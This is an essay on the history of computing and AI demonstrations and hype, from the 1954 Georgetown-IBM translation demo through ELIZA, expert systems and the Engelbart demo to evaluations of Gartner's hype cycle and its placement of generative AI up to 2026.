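On January 7, 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences, spelled in Roman letters, and an IBM 701 computer printed English translations. One was "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The *New York Times* reported the demonstration on its front page the next morning. Leon Dostert of Georgetown University, who had organised the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, ran the project jointly with IBM.

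Hutchins reconstructed how the program produced its roughly sixty sentences in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. The dictionary had 250 entries, counting word stems and endings separately, each with at most two English equivalents. Number codes on the entries triggered six rules, which made the computer check neighbouring words before choosing an equivalent, or change the word order. For example, the Russian preposition *o* can mean "about" or "of". Its code made the computer check the previous word. If that was *nauka* ("science"), which carried the code 242, the computer chose the second equivalent and printed "science of".

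Dostert's colleague Paul Garvin fitted many of the codes to the chosen sentences. The program translated the verb *yavlyayetsya* as "constitutes" after the word for "law" but as "appears" after "Vladimir", because Garvin had marked the dictionary entry for "Vladimir" to produce the second translation. None of the sentences was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause. Hutchins concludes that with a larger dictionary the program could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same few patterns, such as "Starch is produced out of potatoes." But it could not have translated general-interest sentences other than those in the demonstration, which were the ones the newspapers liked best.

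IBM and Dostert were open about the small scale of the demonstration. The press release gave the number of words and rules, and Dostert called the event "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the Wright brothers' first flight. He also forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" computers might translate important kinds of text in several languages, and told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The Kitty Hawk comparison may have encouraged the optimists, since everyone in the room knew how quickly aeroplanes had improved.

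The Central Intelligence Agency, whose director was a friend of Dostert's, gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years through the National Science Foundation, and nearly $1.5 million later. The researchers studied the 1954 coding scheme for a few months and then abandoned it. Reports of the demonstration reached Moscow, where the KGB soon backed research into machine translation. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) estimated that worldwide spending on such research rose from little more than $10,000 in 1952 to about $3 million in 1958.

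Some later demonstrators went further than Dostert and Garvin. In 1961 a group led by Ariadne Lukjanow, who had left Georgetown to start her own company, showed excellent translations from *Pravda* at a conference in Teddington, England, but refused every request to translate another Russian text.

### The ALPAC report

By 1964 the American agencies funding machine translation research wanted independent advice, so the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), estimated that the government had spent about $20 million over ten years, including $11.9 million from the armed forces, $6.6 million from the National Science Foundation and $1.3 million from the CIA.

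The committee found no measured gain from machine translation. In one test, people who read a physics text in raw machine translation were 21 percent slower than readers of a human translation and scored 29 percent lower on comprehension. The Air Force had staff correct its machine output by hand, which brought the cost to $36 per 1,000 Russian words. A government translation service that used freelance translators charged $16 per 1,000 English words for work that editors judged better. There was also no shortage of translators. The federal employment service had about 500 looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator.

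A much less ambitious use of computers did help translators. The West German armed forces had a computer print a glossary of the technical terms in each document, in the order they appeared. In a trial with four translators, those without the glossary took 66 percent longer on average, and those with it made a third fewer errors.

ALPAC also printed samples from four then-current translation systems beside sentences from the 1954 system. The 1954 sentences read better, and the committee called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins objects that the committee was judging the newer systems against a demonstration. The objection is partly fair. The committee did describe the 1954 sentences as simple or selected, but the comparison made the field look as if it had gone backwards, when it had moved from sentences about potatoes and starch to real articles on space biology.

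Pierce recommended $2.5 million to $3 million a year for basic research on computers and language, but not for translation as a practical goal. Nelson (1967), reporting in *Science*, found only a few American machine translation projects left, including those at Georgetown, the University of Texas and the CIA.

### The fallacy of the first step

Bar-Hillel, one of the first people to work on machine translation, thought by 1960 that his colleagues were misreading their progress. They had solved many problems quickly, but these were the easiest ones. He illustrated the mistake with a Russian sentence of twenty words, many of which have several possible English meanings, so that the sentence has tens of thousands of possible renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three meanings each, only 81 renderings remain. The program has eliminated more than 99 percent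 of the possibilities, but the four remaining words are the ones its rules could not settle. He compared this mistake to what others had called the "80% fallacy", the belief that the last fifth of a job takes a fifth of the effort.

In an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), Bar-Hillel gave an example that became famous. Little John is looking for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A reader knows at once that the pen is a playpen, because toy boxes do not fit inside writing pens, but no grammar or dictionary contains that fact. Colleagues suggested giving the machine such knowledge. Bar-Hillel replied that this would require a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical".

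In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Dreyfus (1965) extended the criticism to the whole of AI. He saw the same pattern of dramatic early success on simple tasks followed by unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving and translation. If any movement towards a goal counts as progress, he wrote, then the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) credited Bar-Hillel with the name "first step fallacy". Success on a small case is weak evidence of further progress unless there is reason to think that the remaining problems are of the same kind.

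Dreyfus also showed how claims grew as people repeated them. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described a chess program that still had bugs but was "good in the opening". The next year the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a philosophy conference that machines could answer a master's moves correctly until some point in the middle game. In October 1960 the program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Simon had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem.

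Opponents of Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus replied at the time. Masterman (1959), who led a research group in Cambridge, argued that "reasonably idiomatic" automatic translation was feasible even if Bar-Hillel's higher standard was not. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for arguing that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Dreyfus had also written that no chess program could play even at amateur level, and in 1967 he lost a game to a program written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

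Computers have since reached many of the disputed goals. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Simon had predicted both kinds of achievement but expected them about thirty years too soon. Machine translation took longer and needed a different approach. From the late 1980s, instead of writing grammar rules, IBM researchers used millions of sentence pairs from the Canadian parliament's English and French records to estimate how likely each translation was. Google launched a statistical translation service in 2006. By 2016 it was translating more than 100 billion words a day, and that year it switched to neural networks. Current systems correctly translate the sentence about the box and the pen.

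Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus were therefore right to doubt the forecasts, but wrong about what computers could ever do. The rules of 1954 did not grow into a general translator in five years or in fifty, and anyone who had funded research because of Dostert's forecast would have been disappointed. But Bar-Hillel also wrote that high-quality automatic translation was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether", and Dreyfus classed it among tasks that no digital computer could perform. Neither had evidence for these claims. Bar-Hillel assumed that people would have to write the encyclopedia by hand, whereas modern systems learn much of what it would have contained from enormous quantities of text. Dreyfus came closer when he wrote that progress would need a different sort of computer, resembling the brain. Neural networks are loosely modelled on the brain, but they run on ordinary digital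 chips.

One of Bar-Hillel's warnings has held up better than his impossibility claim. He thought it dangerous to aim for smooth output that was right about 95 percent of the time, because readers would have few clues to which sentences were wrong. He preferred a machine that left uncertainties visible in its output so a human editor could resolve them.

### ELIZA, SHRDLU and the Lighthill report

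In January 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's remarks into questions. ELIZA searched each sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it, swapped the pronouns and put the pieces into a stock phrase. "It seems that you hate me" became "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can plausibly act as if they know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist asks about boats, the patient assumes the question has a purpose.

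Weizenbaum had hoped that explaining ELIZA would destroy the illusion, but it did not. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he described how his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Some psychiatrists proposed that a computer could treat several hundred patients an hour. Other people saw ELIZA as a general solution to the problem of understanding language. Weizenbaum wrote that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", and he spent much of his later career arguing against handing human judgments to machines. His evidence was anecdotal, and controlled experiments on how people judge language models came much later. No company was selling ELIZA, so users attributed understanding to it without hearing a sales pitch.

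SHRDLU, another MIT program, written by Terry Winograd between 1968 and 1970, did far more processing to produce its answers. It controlled a simulated robot arm on a screen that showed a table, coloured blocks and pyramids, and a box. A user could type "Find a block which is taller than the one you are holding and put it into the box," and the program would work out what "one" and "it" referred to, move other blocks out of the way if necessary, and later explain why it had moved them. This was possible because the simulated world was so small that Winograd could describe every object and every possible action in advance.

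Winograd later said that he had worked through the published dialogue line by line, and that the program had only some chance of correctly answering a question outside it. In a 1991 interview he blamed the pressure to have something to show, which he summed up with the MIT Media Lab's motto "demo or die". He said this pressure had led AI researchers to build "Potemkin villages", which looked good in the demonstration but lacked the structure to work more generally.

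The British Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI and published his report in 1973. He found that no part of the field had produced the impact its researchers had promised. His main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. If a program chooses among ten actions at each step, there are a million possible six-step plans and a trillion possible twelve-step plans, so a method that works on a table of blocks may fail in a real kitchen. He praised SHRDLU but thought its success depended on its tiny world.

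John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", replied that researchers had always known about the combinatorial explosion and that much of their work was finding ways around it. He was right that a large space of possibilities does not make a problem insoluble, as Deep Blue later showed in chess, but nobody had yet shown how to make programs work outside the small worlds, as Lighthill had said. The Research Council then concentrated its AI funding on a few universities. Large sums returned only in 1983, when the government launched the Alvey programme, worth about £350 million over five years, including industry's share.

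American military funders also became stricter. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, spent about $15 million between 1971 and 1976 on programs to understand speech. One of them, Harpy, built at Carnegie Mellon University, met the targets by handling 1,011 words and misunderstanding only about 5 percent of sentences. But it accepted only sentences that followed a fixed grammar, and it ran far more slowly than people talk. DARPA declined to fund the next stage.

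### Expert systems and Lisp machines

In the 1980s private companies began to spend heavily on AI. They bought or built expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules gathered from specialists. The most famous success was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital sold its VAX computers in many combinations of parts, and staff often forgot a cable or chose incompatible components. From 1980 XCON checked the orders and worked out the layouts, and by 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders.

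The usual estimate is that XCON saved Digital $25 million a year. In 1989 two of its managers put the return from XCON and several related systems at more than $40 million a year. Both figures came from the company, which had no comparison group of orders handled without XCON, so the exact amounts are uncertain. But Digital relied on XCON daily for years, so it was clearly more than a demonstration.

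Other companies copied Digital in the hope of similar savings, and by 1985 firms were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI. Japan's government began its Fifth Generation project in 1982 and spent more than $400 million on it over ten years. DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which cost about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993.

XCON had unusual advantages, since its task had clear right answers, there were tens of thousands of similar orders, and the experts could explain what they knew. Even so, its rules grew from several hundred to more than 10,000, and Digital needed permanent staff to revise them as its products changed. Many other tasks lacked those advantages. Hawley (2019), in *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the characteristic weakness of expert systems "brittleness", meaning that a small step outside the situations their rules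 covered could make them fail completely.

Hardware suppliers suffered the sharpest fall. Researchers wrote many AI programs in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on ordinary computers, so Symbolics, Lisp Machines Inc. and others sold machines designed for it at up to about $100,000 each. By 1987 general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun could run Lisp about as well for much less money, and within about a year the Lisp machine market, worth roughly half a billion dollars, had collapsed. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987, and Symbolics sought bankruptcy protection in 1993. These companies would probably have lost to cheaper hardware even if every expert system had worked.

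In 1984, Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, who had lived through the funding cuts of the 1970s, warned a meeting of AI researchers that business enthusiasm was out of control and that another AI winter would follow. Gartner's analysts later used the label "phoenix" for technologies like AI that keep coming back after disappointment.

### The demonstration as theatre

The researcher Wally Smith interviewed people who give and watch demonstrations of software for large organisations, and he calls such an event a "Theatre of Use". The demonstrator plays a future user, such as a clerk with an urgent order, and acts out their working day. Smith draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who argued that people make sense of an event by deciding what kind of event it is, so they understand a blow on a stage differently from one in a street. A software demonstration is several kinds of event at once.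 The program is really running, but the clerk and the order are invented and the office that will use the program is a guess, so the audience takes the display partly as fact and partly as fiction.

People misunderstand something when they put it in the wrong category. Demonstrators may simulate a missing function or follow the one path through the program that works. They may also rely on their own credibility, for example by posing as someone who knows the customer's trade. Robert Boyle and Michael Faraday also performed for audiences, but they were showing how air or electricity behaves. The demonstrators Smith describes are showing how an organisation might behave, and they cannot bring the organisation into the room.

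*Demo or Die* (1996), by Wagner and Capucciati, two designers at Sun Microsystems, describes how they built a demonstration of NEO, a set of tools for assembling business software from reusable parts. The presenter played a salesperson at an invented retail chain, Good Buys, who adds a sales promotion to the shop's order system. In practice, developers would have done this with a special tool, but the designers replaced it with a simple window that looked realistic. They write that they faked things only when time was short or the unfinished software was too slow or lacked a feature. Programmers in the audience wanted to see every step before they would believe it, while industry analysts found the same part of the demonstration far too detailed.

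The most admired computer demonstration of the period was also a theatrical performance. On December 9, 1968, Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute spent ninety minutes operating a computer in Menlo Park from a stage thirty miles away in San Francisco, before about a thousand computer professionals. Using a mouse, he edited text on a screen, followed links between documents, and worked on a shared page with a colleague whose face appeared beside it. For part of the time he played an ordinary user, sorting a shopping list and planning errands on a map. Most of the audience had only used computers by handing in punched cards.

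Almost everything Engelbart showed slowly became normal. ARPA (now DARPA) had paid for much of the work, but support dwindled in the 1970s, and in 1977 his institute sold the system to the company Tymshare. Several of his engineers moved to Xerox, which made the ideas easier to use and in 1981 sold them in an office workstation priced at over $16,000. Apple's Macintosh brought the mouse to a wider public in 1984, at $2,495, and links between documents spread with the World Wide Web in the 1990s. Engelbart earned almost nothing from the mouse. His institute held the patent, which expired in 1987, and he said it had licensed the invention to Apple for about $40,000.

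A viewer in 1968 had better grounds for confidence than a viewer in 1954. Engelbart's team used its system for daily work, whereas nobody at Georgetown translated documents with the 701. Engineers also understood the main obstacle, which was that each user needed an expensive screen and a share of an expensive computer. Moore's law already suggested that electronics would keep getting cheaper. Dostert's obstacle was the meaning of words, and nobody knew how to measure progress on it. But a viewer in 1968 could still have misjudged the timing. Engelbart's commands took long practice to learn, and his larger aim, to make groups of people much better at solving hard problems together, is difficult to test even now.

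## Gartner's hype cycle and what tests of it found, 1995 to 2026

People who watched Engelbart's 1968 demonstration could see that it was important, but not how long the technology would take to reach their own offices. By the 1990s, managers who bought technology for large companies faced that question about dozens of products a year. Gartner, an American firm that sells them research and advice, addressed it with the hype cycle, a chart with a curve that rises, falls and rises again. Gartner's analysts mark each new technology on the curve with a dot to show how far it has moved from first excitement towards ordinary use.

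### Where the curve came from

Howard Fosdick described the pattern behind Gartner's curve before the chart existed. His article *The Sociology of Technology Adaptation* appeared in a trade magazine, *Enterprise Systems Journal*, in 1992. According to David Gerard, a cryptocurrency critic who has traced the chart's history, Fosdick drew a graph in which publicity for a new technology peaks well before the technology is useful to a company's computing department. Fosdick wanted to help readers identify technologies that would last. His test was whether early users could say from experience, "it works, because it worked for us." He admitted that he had not measured anything.

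Jackie Fenn, who had joined Gartner the year before, drew her own version in a 1995 report, *When to Leap on the Hype Cycle*. Gerard describes it as an adaptation of Fosdick's graph. Fenn told Pollock and Williams that she took the names of the stages partly from John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress*, in which a traveller sinks into a bog called the Slough of Despond on the way to the Celestial City. She said economists' theories of long waves also influenced her. Unlike Fosdick, who left open whether a given technology would survive its hype, Fenn included a recovery in her curve.

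Fenn meant the chart as a warning to buyers and had published it only once when clients at conferences began asking when she would update it. Other Gartner analysts then applied the curve to their own fields, and one of them used it in 1999 to forecast the dot-com crash, which Fenn saw as validation of the curve. Comms Business reported that by 2009 Gartner was assessing 1,650 technologies in 79 areas.

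Linden and Fenn (2003) gave the fullest early account of the method in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, a guide for Gartner's clients. They described the five stages roughly as follows.

| Stage | What happens | Share of target customers using it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology trigger | A breakthrough, public demonstration or press release attracts interest; usually only laboratory prototypes exist | None |
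| Peak of inflated expectations | Start-ups crowd in with expensive early products that need a lot of customising | Almost none |
| Trough of disillusionment | Early trials fail publicly; suppliers merge or close; the survivors improve their products | Under 5 percent |
| Slope of enlightenment | Second- and third-generation products appear and a wider range of companies tries them | Under 5 percent, rising to about 30 |
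| Plateau of productivity | Products work with little customising and most companies begin to buy | About 30 percent and climbing fast |

The name of the last stage is confusing because only the hype levels off there, while adoption is on the steepest part of its S-shaped curve.

### How analysts place a technology

Linden and Fenn wrote that analysts agree on a technology's position on the curve by judging both its hype and its maturity. Early on the curve they rely more on hype, because they know little else about the technology, and later they rely more on performance and adoption. In 2003 Gartner labelled the vertical axis "visibility", which a researcher could approximate by counting news articles. Later charts label it "expectations", which is harder to count. Peter and Riemer, of the University of Sydney, stress that no single measure determines where a technology is placed.

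Each technology also has its own vertical scale. In 2003, mesh networks, which pass data from device to device, mattered mainly to companies that ran wireless networks, so even at their peak they might have gotten less publicity than a more popular technology in its trough.

The analysts whom Pollock and Williams interviewed described a lot of argument over the charts. Each dot has an owner, and whoever assembles a chart has to collect dots from dozens of colleagues, sometimes hundreds. Analysts draw on financial forecasts, supplier briefings, conversations with clients and Google Trends, which tracks what people search for. Experienced analysts said that newer ones tended to move dots forward every year whether or not adoption had grown. One analyst insisted that Gartner never moves a dot backwards, because that would mean admitting a mistake. But THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom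 in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) reported that Gartner had moved cloud AI services, meaning AI tools that companies rent over the internet, from the slope back to the bottom of the trough.

Linden and Fenn wrote that a typical technology takes five to eight years to travel the curve, but they allowed for several exceptions. "Fast-track" technologies take two to four years and skip the peak and the trough, because they work well early and run on equipment that people already have. Text messaging and instant messaging spread this way. "Long-fuse" technologies, such as email, may take one or two decades. "Phoenix" technologies, such as AI, keep coming back. "Ghost" technologies basically work but attract too few users, and can stay in the trough for years. Others go extinct when a competitor overtakes them, or shrink to a niche, as Linden and Fenn thought expert systems had done.

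These labels describe real differences, but together they cover almost any history a technology could have. They can also become wrong. Video on demand was labeled a ghost in the 2003 guide, yet Netflix began streaming films in 2007 and many households now watch little else. The part that can still be tested is how often technologies follow the curve. Linden and Fenn wrote that most do, because people react in the same way whatever the technology is.

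### A tool for timing investment

Linden and Fenn advised companies not to buy a technology just because it is in fashion, or ignore it just because it has gone out of fashion. They said that how early to adopt depended on a company's appetite for risk. They divided companies into aggressive (Type A), moderate (Type B) and conservative (Type C) adopters, and thought that even Type A companies should adopt before the trough only when a technology mattered to their strategy. They also told clients that other methods, such as scorecards that rate opportunities against each other, worked better for setting priorities inside a company.

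Pollock and Williams argue that the chart later became a guide to when to invest. One analyst told them that moderate companies should invest on the way up, just before the peak. The 2003 guide had expected most such companies to start pilots only on the later "slope of enlightenment". When buyers use the chart to time their investments, moving a dot can change what they do. Analysts said that some large American banks spent their innovation budgets partly according to the charts, and that suppliers sometimes altered their plans to fit them. One analyst recalled clients who had bought a technology early because Gartner expected it to mature quickly, and then could not use it. When Gartner dropped "big data" from a chart, commentators wondered whether the technology had stalled.

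Most of this evidence comes from the analysts, who have a professional interest in believing that clients listen, and Pollock and Williams spoke to few buyers. The effect is still plausible, because a dot on the slope can bring a supplier customers whose money pays for improvements, but as with Moore's law, the engineering has to succeed.

### Tests of the curve

Gartner's analysts place every dot on the curve, so a chart cannot show whether technologies follow it. A test needs other evidence, such as whether a dot moves forward from one year to the next, whether it ever reaches the plateau, or whether news coverage rises and falls when the chart implies it should.

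In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) followed 46 technologies through Gartner's charts for energy and utility companies from 2003 to 2009. They then compared three of them (tidal power, solar panels and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it) with counts of news articles and internet searches. They concluded that "we must strongly criticize the existing approach" and proposed that Gartner use an explicit mathematical model to place technologies on the curve. The news and search counts came from outside Gartner, but Gartner had chosen the technologies. Three cases are very few, and seven years is short in an industry where power stations last for decades, so some of the mismatches with the hype cycle could come from curves that were not yet complete.

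Six years later, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases and found results that did not match the model. Their test relied entirely on Gartner's choice of technologies, which strengthens the criticism because they cannot be accused of picking awkward examples. They still suggested that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries, but within established models of how technologies develop and spread, and without assuming that the three always occur together.

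Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist at Icon Ventures, found nobody who had checked Gartner's old charts, so he did it himself for *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). He reviewed the first emerging-technologies chart, from 1995, and every one from 2000 to 2016. The 1995 chart included object-oriented programming, which became commonplace, and "emergent computing", which people have forgotten. It also showed speech recognition as nearly mature, though it needed decades more. Of more than 200 technologies on the charts, he found only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, that Gartner had spotted early and that had then moved more or less predictably along the curve. More than 50 appeared in only one year.

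Mullany concluded that the median technology does not follow the hype cycle. He thinks people believe in it because they remember the technologies that succeeded and unconsciously remember past predictions as better than they were. His count depends on Gartner's editing. Gartner (2024) condensed more than 2,000 technologies into its short list for that year, and an analyst told Pollock and Williams that a technology may now stay on the list for at most three years, to make room for others. A technology that disappears from the chart may therefore have failed, or may only have been removed for lack of space. The count is good evidence that the charts are a poor record of how technologies develop, but weaker evidence about the technologies themselves.

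*The Economist* published a broader estimate in August 2024 after tracing breakthrough technologies over time. It found that perhaps a fifth went through the whole sequence of innovation, excitement, despondency and wide adoption, and that six in ten of those that fell into the trough never recovered. If both figures describe the same set of technologies, about half of them entered the trough, since four-tenths of a half is a fifth. The other half had no clear trough, and some of these still spread widely.

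The estimate uses Gartner's stages, and anyone repeating it would have to decide which technologies count as breakthroughs and how deep a fall counts as a trough. A list of breakthroughs probably leans towards technologies that did well, which would make the true recovery rate lower than four in ten. Even at four in ten, a technology in the trough is somewhat less likely than not to recover, though a supplier may show a customer the chart as a sign that recovery is next.

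A cheap trial can be worth running even if the technology probably won't recover. Suppose a pilot costs $100,000 and would be worth $300,000 if the technology recovers and nothing if it doesn't. With a four in ten chance of recovery, the pilot's expected value is $120,000, so the company should run it. A manager who thought recovery was certain would pay up to $300,000, but any price above $120,000 would lose money on average.

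In 2013, Harro van Lente and two colleagues compared the hype over three technologies without using Gartner's lists. The three were internet telephone calls, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance and need less cooling than older superconductors. The pattern of hype varied a lot between them. A few case studies cannot show how common any pattern is, but these fit *The Economist*'s finding that there is no standard path. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) notes that other scholars call the hype cycle a "folk theory", a rule of thumb that people use to make sense of events although nobody has established it scientifically.

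### Models that produce the curve

Other researchers have asked what could cause a curve of this shape. The usual explanation, which *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) takes from Steinert and Leifer, adds two curves together. One is a bell-shaped wave of excitement. The other is the slow S-shaped rise in how well the technology works. If maturity follows the same formula as adoption, expectations at time t are

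E(t) = H·e^(−(t − p)²/2w²) + K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))),

where H is the height of the excitement, p the year it peaks and w its width. K, r and m are again the ceiling, the speed and the halfway date, this time for maturity. Suppose excitement reaches a height of 80 in year 2 with a width of one year, while maturity rises at a speed of 1 towards a level of 60 and gets halfway in year 7. Suppose a second technology attracts the same excitement but never works, so that K is zero.

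| Year | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology that matures | 80 | 50 | 14 | 8 | 30 | 57 |
| Technology that never works | 80 | 49 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is a textbook hype cycle, but until year 4 the two technologies look almost the same, and an analyst with imprecise information could not tell them apart. The curve fits a success in retrospect because the analyst then knows that K was large. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* also points out that scholars have said little about how the two curves affect each other, although disappointment can cut the funding that a technology needs to mature.

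*Hype Cycle Dynamics* (Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler, 2018) modelled only the social part. Experts put opinions about a new technology into a common pool, and investors treat the size of the pool as a sign of how attractive the technology is. Every opinion starts out enthusiastic, but the longer it stays in the pool, the more likely it is to turn sceptical, because the technology's flaws have had more time to emerge. Experts keep taking out the oldest opinion and reading it. If it is still enthusiastic, they replace it with a new enthusiastic one. If it has become sceptical, both the opinion and its reader leave.

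A simplified version with round numbers shows how this produces a crash. Suppose two new opinions arrive each week, experts can read ten a week, and an opinion turns sceptical after waiting eight weeks. At first the pool is small, so experts read every opinion while it is still enthusiastic and put it back, and the pool grows by two a week. As it grows, the waits get longer. After 48 weeks, when the pool holds 96 opinions, experts begin to find ones that have waited eight weeks and turned sceptical. From then on ten leave each week and only two arrive, so ten weeks later the pool is down to 16. The remaining opinions have waited less than eight weeks and are still enthusiastic, so the pool starts to grow again.

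Hashemi and colleagues trace the crash to the delay between forming an opinion and reconsidering it, and argue that hype cycles can arise among rational people. They focused mainly on the rise and the disillusionment, but in the simplified version of their model, interest also recovers, although the technology has not changed. The result depends on assuming that every new opinion is enthusiastic, which is more realistic in the early months of a fashionable technology than in its later years.

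*Modeling Hype*, a 2026 conference paper, simulates how a technology's performance and people's expectations affect each other. In its model, expectations follow perceived performance, and media coverage amplifies them. Adoption brings in money for further development, which improves the technology until it nears a limit. In the simulations, expectations overshot, adoption slowed after performance disappointed people, and both recovered as the technology improved. The depth of the trough depended mainly on how strongly the media reacted, how slowly people adjusted their expectations and how fast developers learned. This feedback was enough to produce the hype cycle's pattern in the model, but the simulations were preliminary and had not yet been fitted to data from any industry.

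Tomoya Akiyama, Yin Long and Yoshikuni Yoshida extended the social explanation in *Mirage of Maturity* (2026). They obtained the whole curve, including the recovery, from social dynamics alone, regardless of how mature the technology is or how many people use it.

If they are right that this can happen, then a revival of enthusiasm is weaker evidence of progress than it seems. Suppose a manager gives a technology in the trough a 40 percent chance of maturing, and then notices people talking about it again. If 90 percent of technologies that mature have such a revival, and 30 percent of those that don't mature also have one, she should raise her estimate to about 67 percent. If social dynamics produce revivals equally often in both groups, her estimate should stay at 40 percent. Nobody has measured these rates. She would learn more from whether customers renew their contracts, or from Fosdick's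 test of whether users can name something the technology did for them.

### Televisions, virtual worlds, blockchains and phones

In 2010 Gartner listed both 3D televisions and tablets such as the iPad, which Apple had launched that spring, at the peak. Fenn had placed cloud computing, the renting of computing power over the internet, at the peak a year earlier, and it had just passed that point. The three technologies were at almost the same place on the curve, but their later histories were quite different.

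Television makers rushed into 3D after the film *Avatar* filled cinemas in the winter of 2009. Shop demonstrations showed a striking picture for a few minutes, but viewers at home needed special glasses and had few programmes to watch. The American sports network ESPN opened a 3D channel in 2010 and closed it in 2013. Samsung stopped making 3D sets in 2016, and LG and Sony stopped in 2017. 3D television never had the recovery that Gartner calls the slope of enlightenment, whereas tablets sold in the hundreds of millions.

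Cloud computing is the example that best fits the chart. Companies worried about security and losing control of their data, but the technology became a normal way to run business software. The trough was mostly in people's opinions, though, because use kept growing throughout. Amazon's cloud revenue grew from $4.6 billion in 2014 to $107.6 billion in 2024.

Hype about the metaverse, shared virtual worlds that people enter with headsets or on ordinary screens, reached a high peak after Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021. In February 2022, Gartner forecast that a quarter of people would spend at least an hour a day there by 2026. Perri (2022), in *What is New in the 2022 Gartner Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies*, listed immersive experiences as one of that year's three themes. Late in 2022, Meta's main virtual world had fewer than 200,000 visitors a month; the original target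 was 500,000. That autumn, Meta showed avatars with legs, which its users had long asked for, then acknowledged that it had used motion capture to animate the segment. The division responsible for the metaverse, which also makes headsets and smart glasses, lost about $58 billion from 2021 to 2024, and no virtual world has come close to Gartner's forecast.

Marketoonist quotes Fenn summing up the cycle by saying that a backlash lasts "until somebody gets it right, often Apple, and then mass adoption." Apple began selling a headset, the Vision Pro, for $3,499 in February 2024, but mass adoption did not follow. Headsets may still succeed, and virtual reality was already a niche technology in the 2003 guide, so it could turn out to be another phoenix.

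Enterprise blockchain failed for a different reason. A blockchain is a record that many parties keep jointly and no single one controls, and companies hoped to use one to share data with rivals and suppliers. A demonstration could show that the software recorded a shipment correctly, but not that competitors would agree to depend on it. Bushell-Embling (2016), in *Machine learning, blockchain reaching peak hype*, reported that blockchain was rapidly approaching Gartner's peak. In 2018 IBM and the shipping company Maersk launched TradeLens, a blockchain system for tracking containers. They announced its closure in 2022 because too few other companies in the industry had joined. In the same month the Australian stock exchange halted a blockchain replacement for its settlement system and wrote off about A$250 million.

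Blockchain's supporters often used the hype cycle to argue that such failures were a temporary dip. Gerard objects that during the trough, nobody has evidence that a technology will recover. Blockchains have found a large market in cryptocurrency trading and digital tokens tied to the dollar, but this did not rescue the corporate projects.

According to Gerard, smartphones first appeared on a Gartner emerging-technologies chart in 2006, already on the slope, with no earlier peak. The iPhone went on sale the next year. One analyst told Pollock and Williams that Gartner now teaches new staff to "remember the smartphone". A defender of the curve could count the handheld computers of the 1990s, such as Apple's disappointing Newton, as an early form of the smartphone. Whether the curve fits therefore depends largely on where analysts decide a technology begins and ends, and they usually decide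 this after the event.

### Where Gartner placed generative AI, 2023 to 2026

Gartner had generative AI on a hype cycle in 2020, according to Goldman's *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal* (2024). In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, Gartner put it at the peak of inflated expectations on the emerging-technologies chart and expected it to bring major benefits within two to five years. By 2024 it had passed the peak and was heading for the trough of disillusionment, a decline that All About Industries attributed to disappointed expectations.

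In 2025 Gartner moved generative AI into the trough on its chart for AI and placed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, at the peak. In a January 2026 forecast that put worldwide AI spending for the year at about $2.5 trillion, Gartner analyst John-David Lovelock said that AI as a whole would remain in the trough throughout 2026.

These placements fit badly with the adoption levels in the 2003 guide, where a technology in the trough has reached under 5 percent of its target customers. In October 2025 OpenAI counted 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT, about a tenth of the world's population. Gartner's clients are mostly large organisations, so the trough describes their disappointment with their own projects better than it describes the public's use of chatbots. Linden and Fenn had foreseen this kind of split in 2003, when they put speech recognition on the slope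 for call centres and in the trough for desktop computers. A single dot for generative AI combines uses that are at least as different. The models also improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, so the same label referred to much more capable systems by the end of that period.

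## Generative AI demonstrations since 2022 and what a viewer can infer from them
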